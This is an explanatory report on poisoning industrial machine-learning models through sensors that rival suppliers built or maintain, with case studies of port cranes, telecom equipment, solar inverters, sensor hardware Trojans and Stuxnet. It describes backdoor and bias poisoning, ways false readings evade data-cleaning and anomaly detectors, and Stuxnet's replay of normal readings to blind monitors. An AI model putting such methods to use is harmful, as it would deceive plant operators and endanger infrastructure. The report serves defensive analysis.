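# Data poisoning through sensors that a rival built or maintains

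## What does it mean to poison a model through its sensors?

A port buys its cranes from a company in a rival country, and the company's technicians service them. The port stores the cranes' sensor readings, such as motor temperature, load and vibration, and trains a model on them to predict which part will fail next. If the company could make the sensors give false readings, it could influence what the model learns without direct access to the model.

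Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Since then, most work has dealt with images, text and security software. Here the data are telemetry, the measurements and logs that equipment produces. The operator is the body that runs the port, network or plant and trains or uses the model. The rival is a state or company whose interests conflict with the operator's and which built, supplied or maintains the equipment. That equipment can be cranes, phone masts, solar inverters, water pumps or electricity meters, for example.

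### From the sensor to the model

An industrial control system consists of the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and run a physical process. Engineers usually picture it as a stack of levels, with the machinery at the bottom and the company's office network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists the uses of machine learning at each level. A single temperature reading passes up through the same levels.

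Poisoning a model through its sensors starts when a sensor turns something physical, such as a motor's heat, into an electrical signal and then a number. The sensor's maker has the first chance to alter that number, and anyone who later repairs or replaces the part has another. *SenTrojan* (2026) demonstrated hidden malicious circuitry in 14 different sensors, so this kind of tampering is at least technically possible.

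The number then reaches a controller, a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. Controllers often scale or smooth a reading before passing it on, so whoever writes a controller's software can change the readings it sends. In many plants the supplier writes this software and may also send updates for years after the sale.

The supervisory screens that staff watch sit above the controllers, and above those is the historian, a database that keeps readings for months or years. Many more people can reach the reading at these levels, including the operator's engineers, the contractor who looks after the database, a vendor with a remote connection, or an intruder with a stolen password. CISA tells operators to establish who can view or modify their operational data, especially where an AI vendor has remote or offshore access. It also warns that a business based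 abroad may have to follow its own government's directions against the customer's interest. Someone who edits the historian may leave a correct copy of the reading in a backup or a controller's log, whereas no correct copy ever existed if the sensor itself gave a false reading.

The reading then passes from the historian into a training set. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) explain that staff may assemble the data from historian exports, archived sensor traces, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic clean-up software, and that a fault or manipulation at any stage can contaminate the result. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a team carelessly merges two exports and labels a period of abnormal operation as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues also observe that most studies of industrial anomaly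 detection assume the training data are trustworthy.

Data poisoning affects a model through the data it learns from. Someone with access to the model's parameters or training code could instead corrupt those directly, which NIST treats as a separate attack called model poisoning. Model poisoning matters here mainly because some industrial devices now come with a model built in, so the supplier controls the model as well as the readings.

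In the last step, operators retrain the model on recent data, and the cycle repeats. Retraining is needed because pumps wear, filters clog and seasons change, so the model fits its plant less well over time, which is known as drift. CISA recommends retraining continuously. This keeps the model accurate, but it also gives anyone who can alter readings another chance to shape the model, a weakness that researchers have tested on industrial detectors.

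Data in mobile networks follows a similar path. In an Open Radio Access Network, a design that lets operators combine base-station parts from several vendors, a radio unit at the mast captures the raw signal, and two further units turn it into performance measurements. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of these measurements feed a controller whose applications adjust the network within 10 milliseconds to a second. Others go to a slower management layer, which has a view of the whole network and is where operators usually train their models. A vendor that supplies only one kind of unit would therefore still contribute to the data behind decisions for the entire network.

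A rival that built the equipment has access to the sensor and the controller from the start, and a service contract may extend that access to the historian. The rival therefore has an opportunity to poison the data without breaking in, but this is not evidence that any supplier has done so.

### Bias, degradation and backdoors

Poisoning can bias a model, degrade it, or give it a backdoor. A biased model errs consistently in one direction, as when a forecast of electricity demand comes out 3% low every evening. A degraded model performs worse in general, so the forecast misses by more, in both directions, until nobody relies on it. A model with a backdoor works normally except when a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears.

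Degradation is the easiest to notice because, as NIST remarks, it usually causes a sharp fall in the standard measures of a model's performance. A backdoor is designed to leave those measures unchanged. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled them. The classifier learned to link the patch with the wrong label and then misclassified any picture that carried the patch.

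In backdoor poisoning, the attacker must control data during training, to teach the model to associate a trigger with some output, and again later, to show the model that trigger. According to NIST, it is the only attack in the literature that requires both. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider but in principle a much smaller one for a rival that built the sensor, because the rival supplies readings both before and after the model is trained. That access doesn't settle whether a backdoor would work in noisy industrial data.

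The three types are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. NIST has no category for bias; its nearest is targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output for a few chosen cases. NIST also classifies the poisoning of industrial attack detectors as degradation, although the attack it describes has a narrower effect. The detector comes to accept signals from corrupted sensors, so it misses real attacks. This would be better described as a bias towards calling things normal.

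### Three kinds of deception

Discussions of false readings often run together three different things, and evidence for one of them then passes as evidence for another.

A false reading can fool a person or a controller when it arrives. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists incidents that an industrial operator may face, including inaccurate information that hides unauthorised changes or prompts staff to take the wrong action. For example, if a gauge shows a tank half full when it is nearly full, the operator leaves the pump running. No machine learning is involved, and the deception ends once someone replaces the gauge.

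A false reading can also cause errors in a model that is already trained. Researchers call this evasion, which *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines as manipulating the input to a trained model without changing its learned parameters. The model works as before once it receives accurate input.

Poisoning changes the parameters. The false readings enter the training data, the model adjusts itself to fit them, and the damage outlasts the readings that caused it. Replacing the sensor does not repair the model. The operator has to find the affected data and train again without them, if enough other data exist. (The technique has no fixed owner, incidentally. The study just mentioned uses poisoning as a defence, against an intruder who trains a neural network on a plant's signals in order to copy the plant's behaviour.)

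In a plant that keeps retraining its model, one false reading can mislead an operator, slip past a detector, and then stay in the data historian until the next training run collects it. This is one reason people confuse these attacks, but each stage needs its own evidence. Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or the line from it, report something other than what is there. A demonstration of spoofing shows that false readings are possible. To show poisoning, a researcher must also show that the readings survive data cleaning, that enough of them reach the training set, and that the model trained on them behaves differently in a way that matters.

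### How this differs from poisoning the web

The best-known form of data poisoning today is planting text online in the hope that a language model will learn from it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, relies largely on such cases. Its four main examples are Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and of the image collection LAION; the Russian-linked Pravda network, which places its content where AI developers may later collect it; and a study in which researchers poisoned a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None involves an industrial sensor, although Hershkovitz argues at length that power grids, ports and factories are vulnerable too.

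The rival in the port example controls the sensor, and if that sensor is the only one on the motor, every temperature in the record comes from the rival's product. An outsider who plants text on the web adds only a tiny share of an enormous collection and cannot be sure that any developer will use it. A manufacturer would face no fixed limit on the share of records it could corrupt, but laboratory tests tend to assume a much weaker attacker. Ozbek and colleagues let theirs add or alter records amounting to at most 10% of the clean training data, and even 1% was enough to cut several detectors' scores by more than half.

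The other difference is that the equipment may have misreported since the day it was installed. Defences against poisoning mostly work by comparing suspect data with good data, so they assume that good data exist somewhere. NIST explains that methods for cleaning a training set rely on poisoned records looking different from the rest. Ozbek and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on clean data that the attacker could not touch, and they concede that this may be optimistic for real plants. CISA advises operators to keep a "known good state" to which they can return. If the equipment has always misreported, the oldest record in the historian is as false as the newest, and a backup only preserves the error. An operator who has readings from an earlier machine can compare the new readings with those, though they describe a different machine.

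The rival's position also has drawbacks. Unlike a false sentence on a web page, a false reading has to fit the physics of the plant, where the power that a pump draws, the flow in the pipe and the level in the tank all depend on one another. Earlier work that Ozbek and colleagues review found that a realistic manipulation of industrial data must respect those constraints, which makes it a different problem from fooling an image classifier. If another company made the neighbouring sensors, a false value from the rival's sensor may show up as a disagreement with their readings. The rival also has its name on the equipment and a contract to lose, whereas anyone can publish a web page.

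Hershkovitz would reply that discovery is less likely than this suggests, because the errors of a poisoned grid or port model would look like ordinary drift and inefficiency. That seems plausible, but it also means that an operator who finds a model drifting has learned almost nothing about whether anyone intended it.

### Which models are at issue

According to CISA, predictive models are found at the levels where the machinery runs, while language models are mostly on the business network, so chatbots play little part in this kind of poisoning. Five kinds of model matter most.

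Anomaly detectors learn what normal readings look like and raise an alarm when readings differ. They are a natural target because an attacker who can change what counts as normal can keep other things from raising an alarm. Demand forecasts predict how much power, water or cargo handling an operator will need, so an error leads to a bad schedule. Maintenance predictors estimate when a part will fail. CISA describes a hypothetical one meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, and names a fairly mild risk, that the owner replaces equipment too early. A predictor that erred the other way would let a failing generator keep running. Data-built controllers adjust the machinery themselves, using a model of the plant learned from its records. CISA urges caution with them because a problem can escalate before the staff notice it. Network optimisers do similar work in phone networks, steering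 traffic between cells or saving energy.

### A worked example

The simplest anomaly detector learns two numbers, the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically stray from the average. Suppose a motor's true temperature averages 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm sounds when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average. The detector then accepts anything from 57 to 63 degrees, and in normal running it raises a false alarm about three times in a thousand readings.

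If the sensor always reads 2 degrees too high, from the first day, the detector learns an average of 62 and a band of 59 to 65. A true temperature of 64 shows as 66 and sets off the alarm, as it would with an accurate sensor. Because the error shifts the readings and the band by the same 2 degrees, this detector sounds at the same true temperatures as before.

The error would matter to other systems. A controller set to keep the reading at 60 would hold the motor at a true 58 for as long as the error lasted.

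The detector does become less accurate if the same error is present during training and then disappears. The band is still 59 to 65, but the readings are now correct, so a true 64 passes without an alarm. About one normal reading in six also falls below 59 and sets off a false alarm. If the error instead begins only after training, the band is the correct 57 to 63, but the readings centre on 62. Normal temperatures that read above 63 then set off false alarms, and a true 56, which should raise an alarm, reads as 58 and does not.

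Poisoning the spread can be harder to notice. Suppose the readings in the training data swung about more than the temperature did, so that the spread looks like 2. The average is still 60, but the band widens to 54 to 66. Once the readings are accurate again, a true 65 passes, even though it is five real spreads above the average and would almost never occur by chance. The wider band also causes no extra false alarms that might make the staff suspicious. Had the data made the spread look like 0.5, the band would have shrunk to 58.5 to 61.5, and roughly one normal reading in eight would have set off the alarm until somebody switched the detector off. Widening the band biases the detector towards "normal", while narrowing it degrades the detector. A detector this simple cannot hold a backdoor, because two numbers cannot encode an exception that applies only when a trigger appears, but larger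 models can hold one.

An inaccurate sensor is therefore not necessarily dangerous to a model. The detector still worked when a sensor was off by the same amount every day, but it failed when the relation between the sensor's readings and the true values differed between training and use.

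## What access have rival suppliers had to ports, phone networks and power grids?

A supplier could in principle build a sensor that starts or stops misreporting later, but it would have much more control if it still had access to the sensor after delivery. An operator therefore needs to know who can connect to its equipment as well as who built it.

Governments, consultants and journalists have found that rival suppliers have some access to ports, phone networks and power grids. They have also drawn conclusions about what a hostile supplier might do with it, and news coverage tends not to separate those conclusions from the findings. The suppliers dispute parts of both.

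### Ports

Ship-to-shore cranes are the quayside machines that lift containers on and off ships. Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a subsidiary of the state-owned China Communications Construction Company, has the largest share of the world market by sales revenue, according to the US Maritime Administration (MARAD, 2024). Its share in US ports is close to 80%, according to a September 2024 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

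Much of ZPMC's access is designed into the cranes. MARAD says that people can control, service and program them remotely, depending on how each crane is configured. A crane maker has an ordinary reason to want this, since a technician can diagnose a fault from abroad without making the port wait for a visit. In Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Sees Cyber Vulnerabilities In Chinese-Built Port Cranes*, Rear Admiral John Vann of the US Coast Guard's cyber command nevertheless described the open connections that let outsiders monitor and maintain the cranes as built-in vulnerabilities. He also said that Coast Guard inspections had found no evidence of tampering or malware.

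The House committees concluded that ZPMC had pressed port operators to let it keep its remote access. The Watch (2024), a US military magazine, quotes their finding that some ports insisted on securing their equipment "but many cave to the pressure". It is unclear from this how many ports gave in, or whether ZPMC could change the cranes' settings as well as view their data. The second question matters more for poisoning.

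The finding that drew the most attention concerned cellular modems, which connect machines to the mobile phone network. In March 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in *Letter to DHS on CCP-Backed Company Operating at U.S. Ports* (2024), described modems on crane components at one US seaport. Investigators had found another at a second port, in the server room that housed the cranes' firewall and networking equipment. Some of the modems had active connections to the parts that operate the cranes, and none appeared in any contract between the ports and ZPMC. A firewall filters traffic between a port's network and the outside world, but a modem has its own route out, so its traffic may bypass the firewall.

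The committees added in their September report that the modems were attached to Linux computers on the cranes. Matishak, in *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says*, notes that the committees did not specify the exact nature of the modems. A modem might only send readings out, or it might also let someone send commands in. The report's classified annex may contain the answer.

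The committees were less certain about the modems than the word "backdoor" implies. In March they stated that ZPMC had installed the components, but they admitted that they could not verify when or why anyone had installed the modems. Without a date, it is hard to rule out that a port's own technician or a contractor fitted them years after delivery. The committees also wrote in March that the components did not seem to contribute to the cranes' operation, which raised "significant questions as to their intended applications". By September they had concluded that the modems were there to collect usage data. Some port staff had already told them that they believed the modems were for maintenance, monitoring or usage data. By then the committees and the staff largely agreed about what the modems did, and the dispute was over whether data collection that nobody had ordered was a threat.

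The Houston Herald reported that ZPMC denied responsibility for the modems in an April 2024 letter to the committees' staff. ZPMC also told the committees that it could not answer their questions in writing without first consulting the Chinese government, and its American lawyers later said that Chinese law required Beijing's approval. The committees could reasonably treat this as a sign of state control, but it reveals little about the modems, since a company with nothing to hide would face the same law. CISA warns about foreign suppliers that answer to their own government before their customers, and ZPMC's response shows that it does so at least when a foreign legislature is asking.

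The American Association of Port Authorities, which represents the ports, said it knew of no security breach caused by any crane. This is good evidence against sabotage that stops a crane, because ports would notice. It is much weaker evidence against slightly wrong readings, which nobody may have had a reason to check, but that weakness is not evidence that cranes gave wrong readings.

According to Matishak, many of the contracts the committees reviewed let third-party contractors send critical internal components to ZPMC, which installed them. This finding has had less coverage but may matter more for telemetry, because a neighbouring sensor from another company is a weaker check on the rival's readings if it passed through the rival's factory on its way to the port. The committees had separately asked ABB, a Swiss engineering company, to explain its commercial relationship with ZPMC, and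 they complained that it did not cooperate in good faith. They also worried that ZPMC's closeness to the Chinese navy's main shipyard gave intelligence agencies an opportunity to modify equipment. They established only that the opportunity existed, and the Coast Guard inspectors had found no sign that anyone had used it.

The committees also cited the FBI's 2021 discovery of intelligence-gathering equipment aboard a ship delivering ZPMC cranes to Baltimore. Because the equipment was on the ship, it may be some evidence of spying on the port, but it is very weak evidence about whether the cranes report their own condition accurately.

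Ports can't quickly end this dependence by buying from other suppliers. *STS 2025 order book & trends* (van der Poel, 2026) covers 197 ship-to-shore cranes delivered to deep-sea container ports in 2025, based on news reports and terminal operators' websites. Almost 70% came from ZPMC, and two other Chinese makers, HHMC and Sany, brought the Chinese share above 80%. ZPMC claims a higher share than van der Poel found. About a tenth of the deliveries went to North America and about a quarter to Europe.

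Van der Poel estimates that a crane works for 15 to 20 years, so cranes delivered in 2025 will probably still be producing readings in the early 2040s. Only about 18 of the 197 cranes were replacements, and nearly all the others added capacity. A port that adds ZPMC cranes beside older ones from another maker still has some independent readings for comparison, at least until the older cranes are retired.

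Intruders can also use a supplier's remote connection. Johnson reports in *Coast Guard calls for better OT security* that Coast Guard teams saw a 71% rise in one year in cyberattacks that used stolen or compromised credentials. The figure covers the whole maritime transport system and does not single out cranes. An intruder who steals a maintenance engineer's password gets the engineer's access, and a false reading sent this way would look as though it came from the supplier.

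### Phone networks

Suppliers can have deeper access to phone networks than to cranes, because an operator sometimes pays the company that built the network to help run it. The best-known case is KPN, the largest Dutch telecoms company, which began using equipment from China's Huawei in its mobile network around 2009. KPN commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Capgemini, which delivered it in 2010. The report stayed confidential until the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* obtained it and published its main findings in April 2021.

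According to the newspaper, Capgemini found that Huawei staff, in the Netherlands and in China, could listen to calls on KPN's mobile network without authorisation or supervision. These included the calls of the prime minister at the time, Jan Peter Balkenende. Huawei staff could also find out which numbers the police and intelligence services were tapping. Capgemini warned that KPN's mobile business might not survive if this became public.

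KPN replied that it had never established that Huawei had taken customer data or listened to calls, and that no supplier had unauthorised, uncontrolled or unlimited access to its network. It said that after the risk analysis it had decided not to give Huawei full responsibility for maintaining the core of the mobile network, the central systems that route calls and hold subscribers' details. Huawei denied that it could eavesdrop.

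Capgemini described what Huawei's staff could do in 2010, while KPN described its network in 2021 and said that it had no proof of misuse, so both accounts could be correct. But if nobody supervised the access, the lack of proof is not very reassuring, because there may have been no reliable record to check.

The KPN report concerned eavesdropping, so it doesn't directly address false data. In many computer systems, someone with unsupervised administrator rights can edit records as well as view them, and the core of a phone network holds records that an operator might use to train a model. It is therefore plausible that Huawei could have altered KPN's measurements, but *de Volkskrant* reported no such finding.

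Britain instead examined the equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded an evaluation centre near Oxford, where security-cleared staff inspected its products for flaws. A board led by the head of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw the work and published yearly reports. In 2018 and 2019 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment.

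Part of the difficulty was technical. Programmers write readable source code, which a build process turns into the binary software that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads the source code learns about the equipment only if its software was built from that code. Inspectors usually check this by rebuilding the software from the source and comparing the result with what the equipment contains. The centre had trouble doing this for Huawei's products, so its staff couldn't be confident that British networks were running the code they had read.

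In its 2019 report, the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software development and blamed them on poor engineering. It said the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei accepted the criticism and pointed to a programme of about $2 billion to improve its engineering. The conclusion clears Huawei of planting those particular defects, but skilled intruders from any country might have exploited them. An operator whose measurements went wrong would then have to consider at least three possible causes: the supplier, an unrelated intruder and the bad code itself.

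Few operators could repeat the British experiment. The centre had security-cleared specialists, funding from the supplier and access to its source code, yet after nearly a decade it still could not vouch for the equipment. A port that hires a consultant to check its cranes for a week would probably learn much less.

The United States chose to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, put the two Chinese companies on its list of national security risks in March 2021, and both were still on it when the list was updated in July 2026. The list blocks approvals for new equipment, but it does not by itself remove a base station that is already working. Congress therefore set up a fund to pay smaller carriers, many of them rural, to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The fund began with about $1.9 billion against approved costs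 of nearly $5 billion, and Congress covered the shortfall only in December 2024, more than three years after the listing.

### Power grids

An inverter converts the direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current that a grid uses. It also measures voltage, frequency and output, and usually sends these readings to its maker or owner over the internet. *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, a 2026 commentary for the International Energy Agency by Levi, Paoli and colleagues, treats inverters as control points in the power system. Both the measurement and the control depend on the maker's software.

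Chinese companies make most solar inverters. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, estimates their share of world shipments at 55%. The share seems higher in Europe. *New EU Economic Security Doctrine flags dependence on solar inverters from China*, from the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), puts it at around 80% for new systems. The council represents European manufacturers that compete with the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but its figure is consistent with the general pattern.

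In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story republished by TechCentral, that US experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems had found communication devices missing from the product documents inside some Chinese solar inverters. Over the previous nine months they had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. It could not determine how many products the experts had examined.

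The two sources' inferences went much further. Utilities normally put a firewall between their inverters and the internet, and a hidden radio could let someone get round it. Anyone who reached enough inverters this way could cause blackouts by switching them off together or changing their settings. One of the sources called this a built-in way to physically destroy the grid. Other experts told Reuters that controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply. The solar council estimates that inverters made in China serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity, so 3 to 4 gigawatts is at most 2% of it.

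The US Department of Energy did not deny the discoveries. Its spokesman said that manufacturers often fail to document everything their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent". The Chinese embassy objected to "distorting and smearing" China's achievements, and Huawei declined to comment. Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no obvious stake in the matter, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and credible named sources (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025).

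Official warnings followed, but they may not supply what Schneier wanted. In August 2025 the Federal Highway Administration told American road authorities that inspectors had found undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) quotes the Department of Transportation, the highway agency's parent, as saying that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", which may include the Reuters story.

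In January 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) warned railways that use inverters to power their signals, level crossings and hazard detectors. FRA's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) describes the news reports as "corroborated" by a Department of Energy report. But that report deals with battery storage and dates from November 2024, six months before Reuters published. It could be independent support, or it could come from the same inspections that the two anonymous sources described, in which case three public warnings rest on a single set of discoveries.

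Two other accounts look more independent. Green Power Denmark, an industry group, said in May 2025 that it knew of unexplained electronic components in equipment imported for the Danish energy network. In Energy-Storage.news' *Standardisation is making US BESS an easy target for cyberattacks*, an employee of the industrial security company Dragos said "we have found" hidden communication equipment in Chinese inverters. He knew of nothing similar in equipment from other countries, but conceded that those countries make far fewer inverters, so inspectors have had fewer chances to find any.

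The best evidence of how common the problem is comes from Department of Energy tests. *The Battery on Your Grid Is a Computer*, a blog post by the security company Insane Cyber, summarises an assessment from early 2026 in which national laboratories examined roughly 30 inverters. The laboratories found no definitive evidence of intentionally malicious wireless functions, but in two cases the inverter's communications did not match the vendor's documents.

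A sample of 30 can rule out a common problem but not a rare one. If one inverter in ten contained a malicious radio, and the laboratories chose inverters at random and would have recognised every such radio, the chance of finding none in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a rate that high is unlikely. If only one inverter in fifty had a malicious radio, the chance of finding none would be 55%. The laboratories probably did not choose at random, since officials tend to test the models that worry them, and this makes the result somewhat more reassuring about Chinese inverters in general.

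The two mismatches fit the Department of Energy's earlier explanation reasonably well. Manufacturers often buy a standard communications board for several products and leave unused parts on it, which the documents for one product may omit. This would produce undocumented radios without any plot. The grid would still contain working radios that its operator doesn't know about, which is a security problem whoever put them there.

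Attention to hidden radios has distracted from the well-known remote connection that makers build into inverters for updates and maintenance. A utility may block this connection with a firewall, but a household with rooftop solar panels rarely has comparable protection, and its inverter typically sends data straight to the maker's servers as part of normal operation. The European Commission's economic security doctrine, as ESMC summarises it, lists Chinese suppliers' access to operational data from the grid as a separate risk from manipulation.

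In November 2024, installed inverters from the Chinese company Deye reportedly stopped working in the United States, apparently because of a dispute between the company and its distributors over where they could sell them. If that account is right, the maker's software determined whether equipment in customers' homes would run. Nobody reported any false readings, and the motive seems to have been commercial.

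No one has shown that a state used such access against a grid. The German broadcaster DW reported no known case of Chinese-made inverters shutting down part of a European grid, but it quoted the security expert Swantje Westphal as saying that the threat was real. The US government added foreign-made inverters to its list of security risks in July 2026 based on what might happen. In the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), officials say that vulnerabilities "could enable" foreign firms to switch inverters off or collect data through them. The listing covers inverters made in any foreign country, whatever the nationality of the company, so it isn't a finding about Chinese radios.

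The notice also lists foreign-made advanced robots, and for those the officials mention attacks that manipulate a machine's data. The passage they quote about inverters mentions disconnection, surveillance and data theft, but not false readings. Most public debate about inverters also focuses on those three risks.

### How far the evidence goes

These cases are easier to compare when sorted into four levels. At the first, the supplier or someone else has a way to reach the equipment. At the second, they can use that access to read the data, and at the third, they can alter it. These three levels describe what someone could do, while the fourth requires that false readings actually reached a model's training data and changed how the model behaved.

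| Case | What people have documented | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| Modems on ZPMC cranes | Modems that ports had not ordered, some with active connections to operating parts | A channel exists; reading is likely, given the committees' own view that the modems collected usage data |
| ZPMC's remote maintenance | Cranes that people can service and program remotely, if the port's configuration allows it | Data can be altered, by inference |
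| Huawei at KPN | A consultant's finding, which Huawei disputes, that its staff could listen to calls | Data can be read |
| Huawei equipment in Britain | Serious software defects and no sign of state interference | A channel exists, for any intruder able to exploit the defects |
| Undocumented radios in inverters | Radios missing from product documents; makers and numbers not public | A channel exists |
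| Ordinary inverter connections | Remote monitoring and updates as a normal feature | Data can be altered, by inference |

Most of the cases that made headlines involved low levels of access. Ordinary maintenance gives a supplier more, because whoever can reprogram a controller or update an inverter's software can, in principle, change the numbers it reports. Ports and households usually know about these connections, and many agreed to them, so an operator that searched its equipment for secret radios and found none would still not know whether its readings were true.

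A supplier that can reprogram equipment can't necessarily falsify its readings. A supplier's engineer may have access to the software that moves a crane but not to the part that records motor temperature, and a port can limit a remote session to viewing. MARAD says that access depends on how each crane is configured, so the answer will differ from port to port. None of these cases includes a demonstration of someone changing a reading through the supplier's connection while the operator watched.

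None of the cases reaches the top rung, partly because the investigators were looking for radios, malware, software defects and signs of eavesdropping, not for an affected model. To find an altered reading, someone would have to put a trusted instrument beside the supplier's sensor and compare the two for long enough to tell a deliberate change from ordinary wear. To find an affected model, they would also need to know which readings the operator trained it on.

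## Can a sensor be made to report false readings?

False sensor readings are well documented. Researchers have produced them in laboratories, and attackers have produced them in a uranium plant, a city's heating system and thousands of ships. Nobody has caught a supplier using its connections to change a reading, and as far as anyone knows, these attackers were outsiders. To attack the uranium plant and the heating system, they first had to gain the kind of access a supplier already has.

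### Four places to falsify a reading

An attacker can spoof a sensor by interfering with the physical signal it picks up, a component inside it, the software that turns its output into a number, or the line that carries the number to a controller.

Interfering with the physical signal works because sensors respond to more than they are meant to measure. A microphone built for audible sound also reacts to ultrasound, for example. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that exploit such side effects. Most of the studies it covers assume the attacker cannot touch the sensor but can practise beforehand on an identical one. Many of the attacks have worked only in laboratories, and some researchers doubt they would be practical elsewhere. Still, Xiao and colleagues found no complete protection in the wider system, since even combining several sensors stops only some attacks. Once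 a customer has installed a sensor, its manufacturer has no special access to the air around it, but probably knows its weaknesses better than anyone.

A rival that builds a sensor has access to its components and software, as does anyone who later services it. The software includes the calibration, the setting used to convert voltages into temperature or pressure readings. Changing the calibration changes every later reading. Maintenance staff routinely recalibrate sensors, so a log entry recording a technician's change would not look suspicious.

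Anyone who can send messages on the plant's network can reach the line that carries the sensor's readings, and this may include a maintenance contractor with a remote connection. Whoever builds or maintains the sensor can reach its components and software, and often the line, without breaking in, while an outsider usually has to break in to reach any of them.

### A hidden change inside the sensor

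A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a physical component that stays dormant until triggered. Most earlier research dealt with digital chips. *SenTrojan* is the first systematic study of Trojans in a sensor's analogue circuits, where the reading is still a varying voltage that no software has processed. Every device that later receives a false value introduced there will process it as genuine.

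Researchers put Trojans in 14 sensors, which included sensors for light, temperature, sound, infrared radiation, pressure and tilt. They then triggered each Trojan by sending the sensor a physical signal from outside. Depending on the design, the sensor reported a fixed false value, reported false values that the researchers could vary, or stopped working permanently. They made 50 attempts on each sensor, and on average more than 95% succeeded. The lowest success rate was 82%, for a light sensor whose packaging weakened the incoming signal.

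The altered sensors also had to behave normally the rest of the time. Before activation, their readings were at least 97.8% similar to those of an unaltered sensor. The least similar was a temperature sensor whose readings differed from the unaltered sensor's by about 2% on average, or roughly 1 °C at 50 °C. An operator who compared the two would probably attribute the difference to ordinary variation, since some commercial sensors have a specified error of up to 5%.

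No Trojan activated by accident, but the longest test of this lasted only 72 hours. If a Trojan activated by accident once a day on average, the chance of seeing no activations in 72 hours would be about 5%, so the test makes that rate unlikely. If it activated once a month, the chance would be about 90%, so the test can't rule that rate out. Over a crane's working life among motors, radios and floodlights, accidental activation could be a serious risk for the attacker, because an engineer may take apart a sensor that suddenly gives absurd readings.

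The researchers tried several sensors in larger systems:

- An infrared detector at an office doorway noticed all 47 people who passed in four hours. Once triggered, a commercial intruder alarm with an altered sensor could be made to miss a person or report one who was not there.
- An altered brake sensor reported no pressure on the pedal, and a simulated car hit an obstacle.
- An altered tilt sensor gave errors of up to 159 degrees. An error of only 30 degrees was enough to make a simulated aircraft roll and lose height.
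- A temperature sensor read as much as 11.6 degrees too low or 27.1 degrees too high. These errors were nearly five times larger than the same kind of interference caused without the alteration.

The car and the aircraft were simulated, and the Trojans were mostly prototypes on circuit boards attached to ordinary commercial sensors. The researchers built one compact version, for a microphone, but they did not put an altered sensor through a real factory or a customer's inspection. In several tests they triggered the sensor from 20 centimetres or a metre away, and the longest range they report is about five metres. A manufacturer abroad would therefore need a person or a device near the sensor to set off such a Trojan.

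The study also looked no further than the false reading or the machine that acted on it, and did not train a model on the altered data. A fixed false value would be a poor way to poison a model anyway, because engineers commonly screen their data for sensors whose readings never change.

*SenTrojan* considers who could make such a change: a malicious insider on the design team, the factory that makes the chip, or someone who assembles or repairs the sensor later. Each would face an obstacle. A designer has to get the change past design reviews, for example, and a repairer has little room inside the casing. The paper also suggests ways to find or block a Trojan. Shielding can keep the triggering signal out, though a sensor must stay exposed to whatever it measures. Inspectors can look for changes in a circuit's electrical properties or electromagnetic emissions, which works better for finding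 added parts than slight alterations to existing ones. Monitoring software can compare a sensor with its neighbours while the plant runs.

The strongest inspections compare the suspect sensor with a trusted design or a trusted copy. Researchers point out that this fails if the same party controls both the product and the reference. If the rival made the sensor, the operator's reference copy normally comes from the rival too. A compromised factory or repair shop would be easier to catch, because an honest manufacturer could supply a good copy.

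### Two attacks on industrial plants

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separated uranium gas. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the industrial security specialist Langner (2013) used the code and photographs and footage of the plant to reconstruct how Stuxnet's two versions worked.

The earlier version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. Operators saw a plant running normally on their screens. The false readings also went to any alarm software that relied on the same values, and to the controllers' legitimate program, which kept running.

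Langner believes, though he is not certain, that this version of Stuxnet also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors. Separate devices that should have opened the relief valves would then have registered any pressure as normal. If he is right, Stuxnet falsified readings in two places, and in the second it did so by misusing calibration, a routine maintenance function.

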